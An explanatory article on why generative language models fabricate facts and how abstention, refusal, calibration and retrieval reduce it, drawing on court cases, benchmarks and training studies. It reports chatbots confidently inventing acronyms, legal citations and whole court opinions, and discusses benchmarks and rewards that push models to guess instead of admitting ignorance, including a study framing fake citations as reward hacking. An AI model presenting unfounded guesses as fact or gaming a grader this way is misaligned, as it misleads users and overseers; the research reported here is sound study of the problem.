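# Abstention, Refusal and Retrieval as Remedies for Fabricated Outputs in Generative Models

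## What are fabricated outputs, abstention, refusal and retrieval grounding?

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, speech or video after training on large collections of examples. Language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text. Much of their output is correct, but some of it is specific, plausible and presented as fact, yet false or unsupported by the model's knowledge or sources. Such content is called a fabricated output or, more commonly, a hallucination. Developers try to reduce it by having the system withhold doubtful answers, training the model to decline when it lacks the answer, and giving it documents to answer from.

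On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and they report the replies in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek's reply began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three are wrong. The right answer is presumably "Production Guild of Great Britain", which appears in a diagram in the paper. None of the replies included "I don't know" or a question about where the user had seen the abbreviation.

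### Invented citations in court

Invented court decisions do more harm than a wrong acronym. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, keeps a running list of decisions from courts around the world that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in a party's submissions. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca*, from New York in June 2023. Two lawyers suing an airline had used ChatGPT for legal research, and their brief cited at least six nonexistent decisions, with quotations. When the court and the other side asked about them, the lawyers filed what looked like the full opinions. ChatGPT had generated those too, and they contained more bogus citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

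Charlotin had 1,522 cases in the database at the end of May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to Robert's (2026) interview with him, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Nadia Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers.

These are counts of decisions, not filings. They exclude fake citations that no judge noticed or that a judge mentioned only in passing, so the true number of filings with invented citations is probably higher. But the database also includes false quotations from real cases, real cases that a party described wrongly, and some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

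Cases have declined in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and he does not think the total is large, "all things considered". He may be right, but the count can't establish it, because nobody knows how many filings people drafted with AI. More careful checking by lawyers would also reduce the number of cases.

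### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

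p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

Kalai and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" as an illustration. If the date appeared often in the training text, nearly all of the probability should fall on the correct month and then on the correct day. If the date never appeared, the probability spreads over many months and days, and the model still outputs one. The finished sentence is equally fluent either way. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens with its own probability, and the model produces it only if that probability is high enough.

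The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that statements in this text aren't labelled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. In post-training, developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good results. They can also teach it to admit ignorance at this stage. Kalai and colleagues trace fabrication to pretraining, and its persistence to how developers score models afterwards.

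Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Any information the model has about PGGB is stored in those numbers, but not as an entry that anyone can look up. Kalai and colleagues remark that a neural network is less reliable than a plain database of publication titles would be.

The prompt is the text the model receives when it answers: the user's question, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that software has added. The model can read this text word for word. A model whose weights hold nothing about PGGB can still answer correctly if the prompt contains the organisation's home page, since it only has to copy the name.

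### Fabrications, mistakes, lies, misreadings and fiction

Some false outputs are closer to honest mistakes than to fabrications. A model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text has support for its answer, but bad support. A person can make the same kind of mistake after reading a bad textbook. Slips in counting or arithmetic are also mistakes in this sense. Kalai and colleagues give the example "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" and attribute such errors to models processing tokens rather than letters.

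The line between fabrication and other errors is blurry, and much of the literature doesn't draw it. Kalai and colleagues also call the letter-counting error a hallucination, and their mathematics covers every kind of error to avoid arguments over definitions. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which includes mistakes but excludes lucky guesses. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, and a test that compares answers with a key will mark that guess correct even though it had no more support than the wrong ones. A published "hallucination rate" is therefore usually a rate of wrong answers, which is related to the rate of fabrication but not the same.

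To lie is to have the true answer and give a different one in order to deceive. A single wrong answer can't show whether a system is lying, but repeating the question helps a little. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Such varied answers are what one would expect from guessing. A system that was lying could in principle produce the same pattern, though there is no obvious reason to suspect that here.

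A model misreads a document when the prompt contains the right information but the answer misstates it, for example by giving a 90-day deadline when the document gives 30. Misreading can be hard to tell apart from invention. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer because the airline's support chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, within 90 days. The answer alone is not enough to tell whether the chatbot misread the policy text or had no policy text and invented an answer. The difference matters to an engineer because supplying the text would fix only invention.

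Fiction that a user asked for is not fabrication, because nobody presents it as fact. Whether it causes harm depends on how people use it afterwards. In an early case in Charlotin's database, a Brazilian lawyer was fined for filing a fable co-written with ChatGPT at the country's top electoral court, though the fable itself was unobjectionable. The same applies to images. A picture of an imaginary railway bridge is fine, but a video of Scotland's Glenfinnan Viaduct generated by OpenAI's Sora shows a second track that the real bridge lacks, and anyone who takes it for real footage will wrongly believe the bridge has two.

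### The dispute over "hallucination"

In computer vision, "hallucination" was once a neutral term for adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image, such as a blurred face. Its present meaning, a false output that reads like fact, spread to the general public after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Many researchers dislike the term. In *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, an essay for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala objects that a person who hallucinates has a sensory experience of something absent, whereas a language model perceives nothing. He also thinks the word makes an ordinary prediction error sound mysterious and shifts blame from the developer to the machine. One replacement he suggests is "model confabulation".

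In medicine, some patients with memory damage confabulate, which means they fill a gap with a false memory without intending to deceive anyone. Confabulation describes the PGGB answers better than false perception does. But it is also a term from human psychology, so part of Marwala's complaint applies to his own alternative.

The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's liar keeps track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, while his bullshitter doesn't care what is true. The three philosophers think a language model is just as indifferent to the truth, and that its true statements are as accidental as its false ones. This describes pretraining fairly well but is less convincing for a model that developers have trained to withhold some answers. OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini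 gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions on one factual test. A defender of the term could reply that training has only changed which sentences the model produces, without giving it any concern for truth. "Fabricated" avoids most of this dispute because it describes the output and implies nothing about a mind behind it.

### Ways of not answering, and answering from documents

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the model lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer reliably. The model may say "I don't know" or ask for more context. A safety refusal means declining because an answer would be harmful or disallowed, whether or not the model could give it. Perfect information would let the model answer where it had abstained, but would not change a safety refusal.

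Hedging is answering while signalling doubt, as in "I would guess". A hedge can be honest and useful, but it has to address the part of the answer that is in doubt. GPT-5's reply on PGGB included the qualification that the letters can mean different things depending on context, but gave no warning that its expansion of them had no basis.

Retrieval grounding means giving the model documents found by search and asking it to answer from them. A search program searches the web or a private collection for passages relevant to the user's question. Software adds those passages to the prompt along with the question, and the model generates its answer from the combined text, with no change to its weights.

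Four invented exchanges show how the classes divide:

| What the user asks | What the system replies | Class |
|---|---|---|
| What PGGB stands for | That it does not recognise the abbreviation, and where did the user see it? | Abstention |
| The home address of a named judge | That it does not give out private addresses | Safety refusal |
| What PGGB stands for | That it may be the Production Guild of Great Britain, but this is a guess | Hedging |
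| What PGGB stands for, with a web page from a search in the prompt | The name as printed on the page, with a pointer to it | Retrieval grounding |

Real replies are often hard to classify. "I can't help with that" could be an abstention or a safety refusal, and a test that doesn't separate the two will overstate how well a cautious model recognizes questions it can't answer. A system may also combine retrieval and abstention by searching, finding nothing relevant, and declining to answer.

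Even a highly capable system should abstain when a question is unanswerable, meaning that it has no determinable answer, for instance because it rests on a false premise, leaves out necessary information or concerns an unknown future. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka asked an early version of ChatGPT about a physical phenomenon she had made up, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon". ChatGPT explained the phenomenon and gave citations plausible enough that she checked whether she had accidentally named something real.

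### Calibration

A system needs a usable measure of how likely it is to be right in order to abstain at the right moments. Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the statistician Dawid's analogy of a weather forecaster. A weak requirement is that the forecaster's average prediction over the year matches the share of days on which it rained. The strict requirement applies to each level of confidence separately, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

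A model can be calibrated without being accurate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration alone doesn't prevent fabrication either. A model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is calibrated, since each date is right about once in 365 times. If it must then name a date, it will almost certainly be wrong.

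Calibration provides a basis for choosing when to answer. A developer can set a confidence threshold, such as a 75% probability of being correct, and have the system answer above it and abstain below it. At that threshold, a calibrated system would abstain on the stranger's birthday but still name the capital of France. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, so a system that answers 60 out of 100 questions has 60% coverage. A higher threshold generally removes more wrong answers, and a system that declined every question would never fabricate, but raising the threshold also lowers coverage and loses some right answers. Declining questions that the model could have answered correctly is called over-abstention.

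## Why does learning to predict text lead to fabrication?

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model pretrained only on true statements will, in general, still produce some false ones. This holds even if the training text includes plenty of admissions such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday". Real training text also contains errors, which should only raise the rate of false statements.

A model that outputs "I don't know" to everything never errs under these conditions, and neither does one that only recites its training text. But both are bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining optimizes for. A model whose probabilities exactly matched those of the text's source would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The theory is about models between these extremes, which fit a large but finite body of text well.

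### From judging answers to producing them

The proof connects producing text with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given text is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the "is-it-valid" problem. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, which include "I don't know", and errors, E. Each test item has a 50% chance of being a valid text drawn from the same source as the training data and a 50% chance of being an error, with every error equally likely. A classifier labels each item valid or erroneous, and its misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share it gets wrong, which would be 50% for random guessing.

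Any language model can serve as this classifier because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as erroneous otherwise. This works well for spelling, which has patterns that carry over to new sentences, but badly for birthdays, because no pattern connects a name with a date.

Theorem 1 then relates the two tasks:

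err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The probability err that the model produces an error is at least twice the misclassification rate, minus the ratio of valid texts to errors, minus a calibration term δ. For all the texts that the model puts above the 1/|E| threshold, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and the total probability they have in the source.

The factor of two comes from the two ways in which the classifier can go wrong:

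- It accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test items, but the model produces this one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- It rejects a valid text. Valid texts fill half of the test, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives the total probability that the source puts below the threshold. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability there as the source does. At most |V|/|E| of it can be on valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them with no more than 1/|E| each. The rest has to be on errors.

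We can check the theorem on a stranger's birthday. Suppose the source always gives a date, and the model, which has never seen this birthday, gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No reply has a probability above the threshold, so δ is zero. The right date and "I don't know" are the two valid replies, so the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

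The theorem would be of little use if δ were usually large, but Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small because pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the source, where p̂ is the model's probability. If we multiply the model's probabilities for all texts above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, δ is the steepness of the loss at s = 1. If δ isn't zero, a slightly different s would lower the loss, so training still has an easy improvement to make.

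This is a weak kind of calibration, since even a model that gives every text the same probability would have it. The argument that models are calibrated in this sense is stronger than the direct evidence. OpenAI's preprint reprints plots in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but they cover multiple-choice questions, not whole statements.

### Facts that appear only once

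Theorem 1 does not give the misclassification rate for a particular kind of fact. For facts without a pattern, one can estimate the rate from how often they appear in the training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the later work extends it to prompts and abstentions.

It rests on Alan Turing's idea for estimating the "missing mass", the probability that the next draw from a source will be something new. The estimate is the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once. This works because if we remove a random item from the sample and treat it as the next draw, it is new compared with the remaining items only if it appeared once. If 20 of the 100 birds seen on a walk were each the only one of their species seen, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

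For a language model, the draws are questions with their answers, and the share that appears only once is the singleton rate, sr. It estimates how often such a question will concern a fact missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue in their supplement that, because nothing in the training data depends on the missing answers, we can treat the right answers as if they were picked at random after training. No classifier can then beat a coin toss on average. The misclassification rate on this share is therefore one half, and the factor of two in Theorem 1 restores the whole share.

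Singletons matter because they indicate how many other facts are missing from the training data. This does not imply that a model gets the singletons themselves wrong, and it may memorise every one of them.

More training text doesn't necessarily reduce fabrication. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural distributions a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the sample, and that people who assemble training text try hard to remove duplicates. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post about a woman eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, about half of the ones a calibrated model generates should be fabricated.

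The full bound, which Kalai and colleagues prove as Theorem 3, holds with at least 99% probability over the draw of facts and training examples:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. The 2 is the number of valid replies (the right answer and an abstention). The term with N accounts for chance variation in sampling.

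If a calibrated model (δ = 0) is trained on 100 million examples, with a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per birthday, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55%. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the third term is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or 1.46%. The lower bound is therefore 20 − 0.55 − 1.46, or about 18.0%. The article's main text rounds this kind of example to "at least 20%", which is slightly above the theorem's bound.

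The constants agree with the supplement. Its general formula has 6 ln(3N/γ) in place of 35 + 6 ln N, where γ is the permitted chance of failure. At γ = 1% this equals 34.2 + 6 ln N, and the 35 in the theorem is 34.2 rounded up.

With fewer examples the guarantee quickly gets weaker:

| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
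| 10 million | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 327,000 | 19.4% | about 0 |

For birthdays alone, N would be the number of statements about birthdays, which is far smaller than the number of documents in a training set. For many narrow kinds of fact, the theorem probably guarantees nothing. Models may still make many errors on such facts, since this is only a limit of the proof. The 20% figure is also illustrative and was not measured on a real training set.

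Theorem 3 also gives an upper bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers to the rest. With the numbers above, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the lower bound can't be far off. The learner also abstains exactly as often as the source text does. Adding "I don't know" to the training text therefore isn't enough, because the model learns how often people write it, which has nothing to do with which facts are missing from its own training.

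### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. ("Monofact" is another word for singleton.) They started with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film database entries, which listed actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 new entries. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false entries rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

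A slope of one half is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns warn that the exact coefficients vary a lot between models and datasets, so the direction of the relationship is more reliable than its size.

They then fine-tuned four small language models on made-up biographies, and the models again fabricated less when the training data contained fewer singletons. They also deliberately worsened calibration by repeating a small part of the training examples several times. In the smallest model, T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut fabrication by about 40%. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it generates those more often instead of drawing on facts it has barely learned.

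The 40% reduction is a poor guide to how chatbots would behave. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's systems, repetition reduced fabrication by only 8–10%, and only when it came at the start of training. Repetition at the end made fabrication worse. The gain also applies to what a model generates freely. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-small for a particular person's details, accuracy barely changed. The paper also lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers, so it is not a fully independent test of their theory.

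Getting rid of singletons may also lead to fewer correct discoveries. The original bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but in science some guesses are much better than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) relaxed that assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, using datasets with different singleton rates, and checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. More singletons led to more correct discoveries. In their theory, discoveries come with fabrications, and if each promising candidate has an even chance of being true, a model makes one discovery per fabrication.

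### False data and ill-suited models

The singleton bound assumes perfect data, but real training text contains many falsehoods, and models reproduce them. Lin, Hilton and Evans called these "imitative falsehoods" and built TruthfulQA (2022), a well-known early test, around them. Bad data explain why a model might repeat a popular misconception, but hardly why it invents a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text. Post-training has also reduced imitative falsehoods, according to OpenAI's preprint.

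A model can also be badly suited to its task even when the data are adequate. Theorem 1 implies that if even the best classifier a type of model can provide is often wrong, every calibrated model of that type must often produce errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the previous two. Such a model can't reliably finish both "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", because both end in "out of". Its error rate on the pair is at least one half, however much text it trains on.

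Letter counting is the modern example. In May 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, missing facts can't explain the difference.

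### Invented references

False references to books and articles are among the most notorious fabrications, but the singleton account doesn't explain them well. Authors want people to find their work, so a typical title appears on a personal page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' bibliographies. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references.

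They suggest that the cause is limited capacity. A model's weights have to store many other things besides titles, so a title that appears five times may still not be memorised. Later measurements support this. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) examined 100 computer science references generated by GPT-4.1 and found that those for papers with more than about 1,000 citations were almost verbatim. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that memorisation begins at around 90 citations and is complete at around 1,200, with volume and page numbers unreliable even for famous papers. Citation counts only approximate how often a reference appears in the training text, but these results suggest that a reference must appear many times before a model memorises it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of references improves with both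 model size and the frequency of the topic, as one would expect if capacity were the constraint.

The singleton rate probably understates the problem, because it counts a fact seen twice as safe when a real network would often still get it wrong.

Pretraining may not be the main cause of fabrication. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Part of the reason may be that post-trained models cite more, and Naboulsi notes that instruction-following could explain the results. But pretraining alone can't account for an increase of that size.

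### Is fabrication inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique from Georg Cantor. They number all the models in some computable list, and number all possible inputs. They then define the right answer to input n to be different from what model n outputs, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the right answer to input n instead differs from the outputs of models 1 through n, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

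The proof is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It constructs a ground truth designed so that the models get it wrong, which doesn't imply that ordinary questions have answers of that kind. A person's birthday, for example, can be looked up without difficult computation. The argument is stronger for some problems in mathematics and logic that no program can solve in general. Xu and colleagues also count any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, which would normally include "I don't know". In their discussion, they concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge.

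OpenAI's preprint describes a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, and it is a more useful counterexample than a system that never answers, because it answers some questions.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, which is that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. There are infinitely many prompts longer than a million pages, for example, but nobody types them. They prove that with good enough training data and algorithms, the probability of hallucination can get as close to zero as one likes, even if the set of inputs that cause it stays infinite. The proof leaves open how much data this would take in practice.

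Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that being allowed to abstain doesn't remove every limit on what a system can answer correctly. For sufficiently rich mathematical theories, any computable system that answers yes, no or abstains must abstain on some statements that can be proved or refuted, or get some of them wrong. This is a worst-case result about formal mathematics and gives no estimate of how often a chatbot will fabricate.

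The Kalai bounds are more relevant to everyday questions, and they depend on calibration. If the model in the example of the stranger's birthday always outputs "I don't know", which the source never does, it puts all its probability on a reply that has none in the source, and δ is 1. The lower bound then drops below zero and no longer rules anything out. Kalai and Vempala wrote in their original paper that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's preprint limits the claim to "base models", which have only had pretraining.

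A model must become less calibrated in one sense to stop fabricating, even though abstaining at the right moments requires good calibration in another sense. δ measures the first by comparing the model's outputs with the text it learned from. The second, which a confidence threshold depends on, requires that the model's confidence match how often it is right. A model that abstains because it puts its chance of guessing the birthday at 1 in 365 does badly on the first measure and well on the second.

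A model must be poorly calibrated in the first sense to avoid these errors, but poor calibration alone is not enough. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that when unseen statements are all equally likely to be true and few of them are, any model that often produces statements outside its training data will very probably fabricate, whether or not it is calibrated. The way to avoid fabricating arbitrary facts is to repeat what the training text supports and abstain on the rest. Post-training can encourage this behavior, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests counteract it by rewarding guessing.

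## Why does later training leave fabrication in place?

Post-training ought to reduce fabrication, since developers can use it to teach a model to abstain. It typically has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of answers in which a rater has marked the one they prefer, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is trained to make the highly rewarded ones more likely.

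Finished models still fabricate, and researchers have four main explanations, which could all be true at once: tests reward guessing, fine-tuning examples contain facts that the model never learned, raters dislike hedged answers, and reinforcement learning mostly uses problems that have an answer.

### Guessing scores at least as well as abstaining

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

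Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives a model its best expected score on a question graded right or wrong. They assume that the grader gives every abstention zero and accepts at least one of a finite number of other answers. The model may be very unsure which answer that is, but the candidates' probabilities of being right add up to at least one. At least one candidate therefore has a probability above zero, which gives it a higher expected score than any abstention.

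OpenAI's preprint describes two hypothetical models that differ only in what they do when unsure, and the one that guesses outscores the one that abstains. Two real OpenAI models come close to this example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Both left the rest unanswered. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

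Having learned fewer facts does not explain why GPT-5-mini trailed o4-mini. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. But GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, while its wrong answers rose by 55.9.

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards score the answer "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice exams), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. An abstention would probably score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

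Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and several of them test mathematics or coding, where a failed attempt isn't usually a fabricated fact. Still, developers publish scores on these benchmarks when they release a model.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence training, even though they only measure models, because developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. They illustrate this with a simple remedy, which is to ask a model the same question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models they tried. But it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% in Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% in xAI's Grok 4, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it.

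This shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers can evidently resist the pressure.

The objection also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning when the reward is itself a right-or-wrong grade. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one makes guessing at least as good as abstaining during training too. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared this reward with a three-way one, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained two open models on the same set of factual questions:

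| Model | Reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Right-or-wrong | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Three-way | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right-or-wrong | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Three-way | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

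The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention in both models, as the incentive argument predicts. It didn't always increase fabrication, though. The Llama model gave fewer wrong answers than before, because training also made it better at recalling the right ones.

Penalising errors doesn't discourage guessing if abstentions get the same penalty. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, gave Llama 2 7B a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was never worse, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, it was the better choice whenever an answer had less than a 60% chance of being right, and the model abstained more as questions became less familiar.

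### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

The example answers in supervised fine-tuning often contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. A model trained on a detailed biography of someone it has no information about may learn to write detailed biographies of such people in general. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) attribute this conjecture to John Schulman and others, and designed a controlled experiment to test it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

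Gekhman and colleagues first sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They put each question into ten prompts and, for each prompt, collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

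The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5–10 passes through the data, when test accuracy was at its best, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes they did a lot. A linear formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, and accuracy is in per cent. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% at the end of training.

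The model also got worse at questions it could previously answer. When it trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the questions it had always got right fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% at the end of training.

Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" prevented most of this damage. With half of the set relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and longer training did not lower that accuracy. Relabelling reduced wrong answers from 57% to 22% of all questions, but also reduced correct answers from 43% to 36%.

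Kang and colleagues more directly tested questions the model can't answer, which are the subject of the conjecture. They argue that a model that can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like, and that it then uses this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first copy's training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, half were B and half were C. Both models tended to choose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses spread over all four letters and the second's moved towards B and C.

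They found the same pattern with short factual questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar examples abstained more as test questions became less familiar. A model trained to give that answer equally often, but without regard to familiarity, did not, so the effect depended on which questions were paired with "I don't know".

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reinterpret the Gekhman result in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, after repeating the experiment with newer open models. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

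They then compared three possible causes: the model might be learning to answer regardless of what it knows, it might be running out of room, or the new facts might be interfering with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model the countries of made-up places. Some had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the cause were a habit of answering or a lack of room, both kinds should reduce accuracy by similar amounts. But a million realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million identifiers cut it by no more than 4.

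With 10,000 facts, the loss was 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of random and realistic name parts, and 10.3 for realistic names. The loss was larger for the types of names whose internal representations in the model were more similar to those of real cities before fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by modelling memory as a single set of weights that stores every fact. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the two names' representations are. They reduced the 15-point fall to about 2 points by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during fine-tuning, and the model still learned the new facts.

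This is strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing. A model could learn to assert unfamiliar things about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without learning to do the same about real cities. The test also used only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how the model treats questions it could never answer. Interference may explain why a model loses facts, while Kang and colleagues' account explains why it doesn't abstain when it lacks them.

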